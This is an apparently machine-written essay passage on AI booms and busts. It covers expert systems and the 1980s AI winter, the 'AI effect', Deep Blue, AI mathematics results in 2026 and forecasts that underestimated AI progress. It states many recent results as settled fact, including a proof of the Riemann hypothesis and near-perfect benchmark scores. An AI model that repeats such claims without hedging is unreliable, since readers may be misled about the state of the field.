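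The best-known success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker DEC. It used rules, 480 in its first version, to turn customers' orders into detailed plans for building their machines. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Researchers and investors founded companies to sell software and advice. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive computers with special processors for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research.

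Governments joined in, partly out of fear of Japan. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed, among other things, to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that without massive public investment in expert systems, the United States would lose the computer industry to Japan as it had lost television and motorcycle manufacturing. Britain started the Alvey programme, which allowed Edinburgh's AI department to hire again, and Europe started ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale military use once computers were faster. One of its tests was a vehicle that could drive itself.

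### The warnings of 1984 and the collapse

In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a discussion at the main American AI conference, which the participants published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described "deep unease" among people who had worked in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster.

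McDermott then described a worst case set five years in the future. DARPA's vehicles fail to roll, Japan's project and every start-up fail, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards computers for large numerical calculations, partly because of government budget cuts. Japan's project ended in 1992 without gaining the lead in computing that Feigenbaum had feared. By then ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough at a lower price, and the market for Lisp machines had collapsed.

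Companies gave up on expert systems because they cost too much to maintain. As Haigh explains, companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. DEC could afford this because the systems saved it $40 million, or almost $700,000 for each of the 59. But a company that hoped to save $500,000 a year and needed ten specialists at $60,000 each would have lost money even if the program made every decision correctly.

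Interest in AI fell along with funding. By 2010 writers used the phrase "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Yet parts of the field did well. DARPA's work on speech recognition had made good progress, AI became a standard part of computer science degrees around 1990, and funding and publications rose in South Korea.

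### Whether the buyers' ignorance explains the booms

Expert systems are a problem for the claim that opacity makes people overrate AI, because buyers could print out and read their rules. One possible reply is that only people with training could understand the rules, and many buyers had none. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) quotes the journalist Mitchell Waldrop telling the 1984 panel that people made "essentially no distinction between computers, broadly defined, and Artificial Intelligence". The website *A History of AI* describes corporate AI groups whose staff had read one book and attended a one-day tutorial.

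But these buyers most needed to know how many people it would take to keep the rules correct as products and prices changed. They misjudged that number, and better training would not have helped, because nobody could learn it from the rules themselves. Even the leading builders misjudged the market. Feigenbaum helped found three companies, and John McDermott founded one.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. University researchers and start-ups brought both to market at about the same time, and both began as bold ideas that many people doubted. Most managers probably understood the databases they bought no better than they understood expert systems. Yet databases became standard equipment in business, and Oracle, which sold them, grew into one of the world's most successful companies. When sellers' claims were sound, buyers do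 not seem to have expected too much of a product because they did not understand it.

Opacity may still have helped the experts' optimism spread. A manager who cannot judge a forecast has to rely on the forecaster, and in the 1980s many forecasters were selling something. On this account, lay observers pass on the experts' error rather than starting it, as they do in the five-link chain. To find out how often this happened, historians would need records of what individual buyers expected before they paid.

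### The present boom compared with the earlier ones

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the last column in Haigh's series, contrasts twentieth-century AI with today's. Governments paid for most of the earlier work, which took place mainly in universities and was seldom used outside the laboratory. Most of the money now comes from investors, and companies use AI widely.

| | Machine translation, 1954–66 | Expert systems, 1980s | AI in 2026 |
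|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US defence, intelligence and science agencies | Governments, investors and large companies | Technology companies, investors and customers |
| Revenue | Almost none | Sales of software and Lisp machines that did not last | $68.1 billion in one quarter for the chip maker Nvidia alone |
| Users | Government readers of Russian | Companies with specialist staff | More than a billion people |
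| Measured progress | Raw output still hard to read after ten years | Good on narrow tasks, little on general ones | Length of software task that models can complete more than doubled during 2025 |
| Opacity | Written rules | Written rules | Billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret |

The number of paying customers probably matters most to whether a boom collapses. Machine translation depended for funding on three agencies that all took advice from the same committee, so one report could do great damage. No committee could do that to AI now, because millions of people and companies would go on paying for programs they find useful. But a few giant companies pay for most of the new data centres, and if several of them decided at once that they had built enough, investment could fall very quickly.

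Progress matters too. Machine translation and expert systems had both stopped living up to their promises before they lost most of their funding. Language models are still improving, and customers don't need knowledge engineers to benefit from a better one, although someone still has to check its output. If progress stalled, customers could keep using the models they have, as companies kept using their databases.

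A fall in share prices would not by itself be an AI winter. Haigh expects investors in AI to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, but people could keep using it, as they kept using the internet after the crash of 2000.

The effect of the greater opacity of today's systems is harder to judge, because both earlier collapses involved programs whose rules people could read. Opacity could worsen a future loss of confidence if a widely used model turned out to have a serious fault that its developers could neither explain nor rule out in other models. With an expert system, an engineer could at least find the faulty rule and change it.

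## The AI effect: why working systems stop being called AI

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task or method as AI once machines do it well. Companies still run a great deal of software built from if-then rules, but hardly anyone calls it an expert system now, and few people would call it AI. Most drivers think of driving directions as part of the map, though phones find the quickest route with methods that AI researchers developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Three of these researchers published one of the best-known methods, A*, in 1968, while working on a robot that had to find its way around rooms.

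One of the three was Bertram Raphael, who is also the earliest known source of the saying that AI loses whatever it solves.

### Forty years of one joke

O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the main versions of the saying.

| Date | Source | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Raphael, as reported by Donald Michie | AI means the problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer" |
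| 1979 | Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI | Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, critics said that it wasn't thinking |
| 1979 | The computer scientist Larry Tesler, as reported by Douglas Hofstadter | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" |
| May 1982 | Anonymous | "If it's useful, it isn't AI" |
| September 1982 | Anonymous | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" |
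| 1984 | Anonymous | "If it works, it isn't AI" |
| 1985 | Roger Schank and Larry Hunter | Once an AI idea becomes a useful system, it is in some sense no longer AI |
| October 2011 | John McCarthy, as reported by Bertrand Meyer | "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" |

The last version is probably the most famous. Well-known books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit it to McCarthy, relying on the same 2012 article. O'Toole could trace the attribution back only to Meyer, who made it just after McCarthy died. McCarthy may well have said it, but by then the joke was about 40 years old.

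The anonymous versions of the joke date from the early 1980s, when investors were eager to fund anything called AI, so it can't have started as an excuse for dropping a discredited name. People began dropping the name later, during the slump at the end of the decade.

### Three theses

Raphael's version is a definition. If "AI" means the problems that nobody can yet solve by computer, a solved problem leaves AI in the way that a patient leaves a waiting list after the operation, and nobody has misjudged anything. Most of the later versions make claims about how people behave, and they make three different ones:

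- The *usefulness thesis*: methods that prove useful get new names.
- The *standing thesis*: tasks that machines can do lose their standing as signs of intelligence.
- The *understanding thesis*: mechanisms stop impressing people who understand them.

Any of these theses can be true without the others. Early AI researchers wrote programs that factorised polynomials and solved integrals. According to O'Toole, they made so much progress that the work became part of the study of algorithms. That fits the usefulness thesis, but it doesn't show whether anyone was less impressed. The pocket calculator fits the standing thesis but not the understanding thesis, since people stopped regarding its arithmetic as a sign of intelligence without learning how it works. ELIZA fits the understanding thesis, at least if readers reacted to Weizenbaum's explanation as he hoped, but it was never useful enough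 to need a new name.

Tesler later said that Hofstadter had misquoted him and that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." This is a claim about what people count as intelligence, whereas Hofstadter's version is about what they call AI. Many people, for example, still call a chess program AI while denying that chess takes intelligence.

### An engineer hears the method

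Brooks (1988), in *AI*, a column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, gives an unusually clear example of the understanding thesis. He had been explaining an AI method in detail to a group from industry when their lead technical member, who was new to AI, exclaimed, "But that's not intelligence!" The engineer said Brooks was just writing a complete program to solve the problem.

Brooks replied to his readers, "that's all there is". He said AI researchers tackle tasks that people previously could not write programs for, and that they had built up tools for this over the years.

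The explanation changed only the engineer's understanding of the method, which was as useful as before and kept the same name. But the story doesn't show that the engineer now expected the program to work less well. A good engineer might have expected more of it after hearing how it worked, and objected only to the word "intelligence". The story is also a single anecdote, told by the person whose work the engineer had just belittled.

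Brooks did not think understanding would always have this effect. He ended the column by predicting that when people truly understood AI, it would seem like a testament to "the creative genius of evolution" rather than just a computer program.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It examined about 200 million positions a second.

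Kasparov had already played an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996. In the first game it gave up a pawn with no immediate gain, as a strong human player might on instinct. He wrote in *Time* magazine that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". Later he learned that the computer had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, so the move was not a real sacrifice. He still thought he had seen some signs of intelligence, though odd and inflexible. By 2010 he was comparing Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. He had started as the one of Turing's two observers who sees a plan and become the one who has found out the rules.

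Hofstadter's change of mind fits the standing thesis. In 1979, in the book that made Tesler's remark famous, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After the first game in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could do without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

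McCarthy, who is now credited with complaining that people disown AI's successes, was also disappointed by one of the most famous, computer chess. Reviewing a book on the subject for *Science* in 1997, he recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI in 1965. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed quickly and reveal how heredity works. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. They would have learned a little science, but mainly they would have had very fast flies. He wanted programs that chose moves with much less calculation, as people do.

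IBM didn't claim the success for AI either. On its website for the match, the company said the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was no.

### When demotion is a correction

Hofstadter's reaction was reasonable given what he had learned. Suppose an observer thinks that one chess computer in ten has some broad ability to reason. The observer also thinks that a machine with that ability would beat the world champion 90 percent of the time, and one without it only 1 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 machines, 90 that could reason would win, and so would 9 that could not. A win would therefore make it about 91 percent likely (90 out of 99) that the machine could reason.

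Now suppose the observer learns that fast search alone also wins 90 percent of the time. Of the same 1,000 machines, 90 that can reason would win, and so would 810 that cannot. A win therefore leaves the probability that a machine can reason at 10 percent, where it started. The observer has learned that chess is a worse test of reasoning than it seemed, and has not changed the standard for what counts as reasoning. A person who makes this correction should also stop expecting a good chess computer to be good at other things.

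Demoting a system is biased when the critic has learned nothing that justifies it. One sign of bias is a standard that nobody mentioned until a machine had met the previous one. McCarthy's standard passes this test, since Kronrod had compared chess to the fruit fly 32 years before the match. Another sign is a standard that the critic applies only to machines. Someone who says a program isn't intelligent because it merely follows a mechanism should say the same of a grandmaster whose brain has been fully explained. Turing expected people to do that, but most critics of Deep Blue were not making that argument.

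The field may seem to keep changing its standard for intelligence even though no single person in it does. If one critic says that chess is the test and another, after a machine wins at chess, says that language is, neither has changed their mind. Hofstadter is useful evidence because he published his own standard before a machine met it.

### What stays under the name

The AI effect seems to complete the claim about opacity, which is that people overrate systems they can't explain. Once somebody explains a system, people discount it and call it something else. They then apply the name "AI" to the next unexplained system and expect it to fulfill the hopes that the last one didn't, so on this account "AI" always refers mainly to unfulfilled promises.

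Brooks described a similar shift in 1988, when expert systems had just gone from boom to bust and investors were turning to neural networks, although these had rarely done anything outside a computer simulation. The newest converts were the most enthusiastic, while those who remembered the first wave of neural networks in the early 1960s seemed less impressed by the second. But expert systems lost favour mainly because of the cost of maintaining them, not because somebody explained them, since their rules had always been readable.

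Suppose researchers start 100 AI projects. Ten years later, 40 of them work and have names such as "route planner" or "spam filter", while the other 60 don't work and are still called AI. Someone who judges AI only by the projects still called AI sees no successes in 60 attempts, although 40 of the original 100 succeeded. If the next project also has a 40% chance of working, this person will underestimate its chances by 40 percentage points. So the AI effect on its own should make people expect too little of anything called AI. It can help raise expectations only if people give more weight to the promises made about the 60 projects than to their record.

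People may give a system less credit for intelligence once they learn how it works, yet still expect it to succeed just as often. A driver who learns how route planning works may stop marvelling at it but will still expect to arrive. Explaining a system can therefore reduce people's awe without changing their attribution error.

### Language models keep the name

Language models provide a test, because they are useful but poorly understood.

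| System | In wide use | Specialists understand how it works | Usually called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Expert systems in 1985 | In some large companies | Yes | Yes |
| Language models in 2026 | Yes | Only in small part | Yes |

Language models are useful, yet people still call them AI and, if anything, increasingly use "AI" to mean chatbots. This counts against the theory that systems lose the name because they become useful. The theory that they lose it once people understand them fits better, since language models are still largely mysterious.

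Four systems are too few to settle whether people stop calling a system AI because they understand it. Expert systems fit that explanation poorly, since their rules were readable and they were still sold as AI. Language models may also be too new to have lost the label. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, whereas route planning had decades to become ordinary.

Older systems are also being called AI again. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists chess programs, machine translation, automatic transcription and the systems that recommend films and products among the technologies that people now call AI. All of these were in use long before ChatGPT. People still know how chess programs work, so the understanding thesis can't explain why they are called AI again. A simpler explanation is that calling a product AI helps to sell it.

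### A name worth having

Bender, a linguist, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term in 1955 while seeking money for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Their proposal covered programming languages, networks of artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves and several other subjects. Bender says they needed a label that would cover all these subjects, appeal to a funder and distance them from cybernetics, a neighbouring field led by Norbert Wiener.

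The historian Thomas Haigh takes a similar view. The abstract of his talk, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as an overhyped brand that people have attached since 1955 to "a rotating cast of technologies" that are only loosely connected. He thinks the brand has only very recently come to stand for technologies that companies can use widely.

If AI is a brand, sellers have reason to use the name when it attracts money and drop it when it puts customers off. Bender notes that during AI winters, researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and image processing, often without calling the work AI. IBM gave its answer about Deep Blue when the name was still out of fashion. The shoe company Allbirds adopted the name in 2026, when it was worth a great deal. Neither choice depended on how well anyone understood the technology.

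Phillips (1999) took the title of an MIT thesis on AI start-ups, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, from the 1984 form of the joke. For a start-up, the joke describes a real commercial problem. Suppose a company sells an airline a program that assigns crews to flights. The airline will blame AI if the program fails, but if it works, the airline will see it as a good scheduling program, and the next company to offer it AI will get no benefit from the success. Patrick Winston, who supervised the thesis, had led a briefing for managers on the business uses of AI in September 1997. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, he reported that "AI is back" and that speakers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney had described products that AI had enabled or improved. Customers who bought these products might never know that they contained AI.

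Sellers now advertise their products as AI, which may raise expectations even when the products aren't opaque. According to a summary line for one of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, branding language models as AI "primes customers to believe they have capabilities they lack". Bender makes a related argument that sellers who call everything AI can benefit from the ELIZA effect even when their systems produce no text. For example, if a firm sells a simple formula for predicting which employees will resign and calls it AI, a manager who was recently impressed by a chatbot may expect too much of the formula, even if the manager can read it.

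This is plausible, but neither Bender nor Haigh measures it. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of managers the same formula, calling it "AI" for one group and "a formula" for the other, and asking both how often they expect it to be right.

Bender writes that the technologies are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, with little in common. That claim is also weaker than it used to be, because a single language model can translate a letter, write a program, describe a photograph and prove a theorem. It remains true of a program that recommends films and one that matches faces. The word "AI" still covers too much, but one kind of machine now accounts for more of what it covers.

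### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is currently the best place to see the AI effect, because machines have passed several of the field's tests in little more than a year and critics have responded each time.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 shocked mathematicians, but that they did not take it to mean AI would make important strides in research, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. The distinction was fair, and mathematicians had drawn it long before. By the following summer, AI was solving problems whose answers nobody had known.

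Some observers then discounted those results as well. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) called them a vivid demonstration of what AI could do, but also an illustration of its limits. It described most of them as either counterexamples, single cases that show a general statement to be false, or applications of known techniques to problems where human experts had not thought of using them.

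The point about counterexamples was reasonable at the time. The same month, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI could also prove difficult statements, but that almost all of the most famous problems it had solved were solved by finding counterexamples.

By December there were enough AI results to check how many were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at the top 300. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human mathematicians' results over the past decade. In a separate count, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 78 (21 percent) of the 372 problems on which OpenAI published solutions or progress on 6 October involved counterexamples. The best-known AI result was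 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained in November with the company's internal models.

The counts depend on what qualifies as a counterexample, which is not always obvious. Gowers gives the example of Ivan Vinogradov, who showed that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim would be that however large a number one picks, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov found a number for which that fails, which is logically a counterexample, but every mathematician would call his result a proof. A stricter or looser definition would change both of djbinder's shares, but it would support the dismissal only if it raised the share for AI far more than the share for people.

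The objection about known techniques needs a different answer. After OpenAI's October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians. Roman Sauer found his favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometrical object with another, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and was "stunned". He also repeated the folk wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks each and apply them again and again. If so, anyone who marks down a machine for reusing a known technique should also mark down most mathematicians.

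Sauer knew the trick well and was still impressed, but this need not count against the understanding thesis, because Sauer understood the proofs but not the model that found them. As Minsky had observed, a proof can seem trivial to someone who understands it while its discovery remains a marvel.

Other mathematicians deny that theorems were ever the goal of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. Mathematicians held this view before machines began to prove theorems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by William Thurston, who died in 2012, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Mathematicians may not have lived by this standard, however, since they had long awarded jobs and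 prizes largely for theorems.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) turns the AI effect into an explicit rule for judging what a person contributed to a paper. Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. A mathematician who spends a month on a calculation would get no credit for it if a chatbot can do it in a minute, but would still get credit for choosing the problem or seeing it in a new way. The share credited to people therefore shrinks as the tools improve. The rule does not belittle the tools, because applying it requires an accurate idea of what they can do.

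Some caution about AI's results is unrelated to the AI effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats a warning by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders see how many problems a model solved but not how many it tried. It may also be unclear what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI models the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3 percent and the others solved none. Tao's objection would apply equally to a human mathematician who published only successes, and a company can meet it by publishing how many problems its model tried. OpenAI has since done so. Its 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that people had so far failed to solve, a success rate of roughly 9 percent, or 6 percent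 using Leech and colleagues' count of complete solutions.

A person can also accept an achievement in full and still reject what others infer from it. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) writes that the October results are an achievement, "full stop", but questions whether they show that superintelligence is just around the corner or that AI will soon "solve physics". People had given the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Frank declines to infer success at one task from success at another, without demoting mathematics. A physicist could test that inference by giving the same model a list of open problems in physics and counting how many it solves.

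## Under-attribution: when observers expect too little

People who discount what AI has already done may also expect too little of what it will do next. The founders of the field promised far too much in the 1950s and 1960s, but many recent forecasts, from experts as well as the public, have been too low. In 2022, for instance, a group of forecasters with outstanding records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

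### How opacity can lower expectations

Anyone who can read an expert system's rules can see what it cannot do. If it has no rule about cables, it will never add a cable to an order. A language model has no such list of rules, so an observer cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or nobody has asked it to use that ability.

Suppose a program can do eight out of ten office tasks, and two managers, to whom it is equally opaque, have watched it do the same three. The cautious manager credits it with only those three, and so expects a success rate of 30 percent when the measured rate is 80 percent, an attribution error of −50 points. The more trusting manager assumes that it can do all ten, an error of +20 points.

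Professional test results can also lead observers to expect too little of AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes repeated attempts at FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, so more attempts seemed unlikely to help much. But ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other model had. The estimate in the title applied only to the models of the day, and anyone who took it for a lasting limit would have been wrong within about a year.

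### Brooks's record

In the 2017 essay that warned against magical thinking, Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This was probably true of programs in 2017, but he offered it as evidence that AI was a long way from writing AI systems better than people do. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that by February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The results were imperfect, but either job would take a person weeks or months and would be beyond a student in the first month of a course.

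Brooks had half expected to be proved wrong. He quoted Clarke's first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admitted that he should perhaps be wary of making that mistake himself.

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. He revised the list in the middle of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

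| Prediction from 2018 | Earliest date he gave | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 | None |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
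| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo, the leading service, was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a city | 2032 | Waymo's service in San Francisco had looked much like this since about the start of 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 | Language models, in 2023 |

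Brooks's cautious predictions about robots have been accurate so far, but a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the technology arrives before then. He thought the parcel robot would take at least ten years and now thinks it will take much longer, so his prediction counts as accurate even though he expected too much of robots.

Whether the taxi predictions hold depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but they can ask remote staff for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions while they waited. Brooks put such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived early but isn't what people had promised. He later agreed to count services with remote staff for his prediction about 50 cities, which still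 looks safe. If he applied the same rule to his prediction for 2032, he may have been about eight years too pessimistic. He could reply that Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. They are also an odd fit for something "beyond deep learning", since he explains that they use the same kind of networks with many more layers. In 2018 he expected the popular press to report by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. He seems to have expected too little of deep learning and too much of robots. The remark about a page of code had no date, so it is not among the predictions he marks.

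### Forecasts since 2022

The low forecast for the Olympiad comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people whose earlier predictions had been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with what happened.

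| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If one event with a 10 percent chance had happened, it would prove little, but here all four happened. They were not independent, because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

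The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Experts also expected too little of AI in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

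People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
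| Fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts predicted most of the benchmark results closely and were too optimistic about one. But they underestimated by almost half how much customers would pay, which suggests that enthusiasm for AI doesn't always lead people to overrate its commercial prospects.

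Forecasts made for 2026 soon looked low. In January, a forecaster who now works at METR predicted how long a software task the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best figure then was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a trend that would bring it to just under 20 hours, and the forecaster guessed 24 to allow for faster progress. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence explains that this estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. The forecaster still raised the December guess to more than 100 hours.

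Results on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, surprised forecasters even more. The best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI reports 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In May 2026, bettors on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* thought the year's best score would probably be between 60 and 80 percent, and gave a score of 90 percent or more only a 4 percent chance. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98.

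Epoch had revised the problems in June, and the number in Tier 4 fell from 48 to 43, according to systems-analysis.ru. That can explain only a little of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 18 of the 48, so if it had failed all five missing problems, removing them would have raised its score from 38 percent to 42. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had seen 28 of the original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55 percent on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 percent on the ones OpenAI had seen, so prior access does not seem to have inflated that model's score.

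The median expert surveyed in 2025 for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not, so they were mainly wrong about the date. If the 60 percent is spread evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, the chance for 2026 is 4 percent.

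Some forecasters now think they used to expect too little of AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the likely date of AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before that, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. But the new forecasts are still untested, and if such AI has not arrived by 2030, the old ones will turn out to have been better.

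### The public and the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the public expects slower AI progress on software tasks than experts do. If ignorance made people expect too much of AI, the reverse should be true. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. This fits the finding by Tully and colleagues that people who know less about AI rate it as less capable.

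The same people also predicted the longest task that a model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The public predicted 3 hours and the experts 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed in May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year.

Other surveys measure whether people expect AI to be beneficial rather than what they think it can do. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may think it is very capable. In paired surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Respondents could also answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, so a person who expected AI to cure diseases and destroy careers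 would not count as positive.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question and found a much smaller gap: 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected a positive effect. One reason may be that its public panel consisted largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. Experts were much more likely than the public to think AI would make people better at solving problems (72.7 percent against 48.6), but about two-thirds of both groups thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

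How a question is asked can also distort a survey of expected ability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked its panel what share of panelists would later choose each description as the best fit. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that people had only these three scenarios to choose from. Another critic pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect one panelist in five to call it rapid, and so should answer 20 percent for rapid progress while giving it no chance of happening. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank it for revising its report in response.

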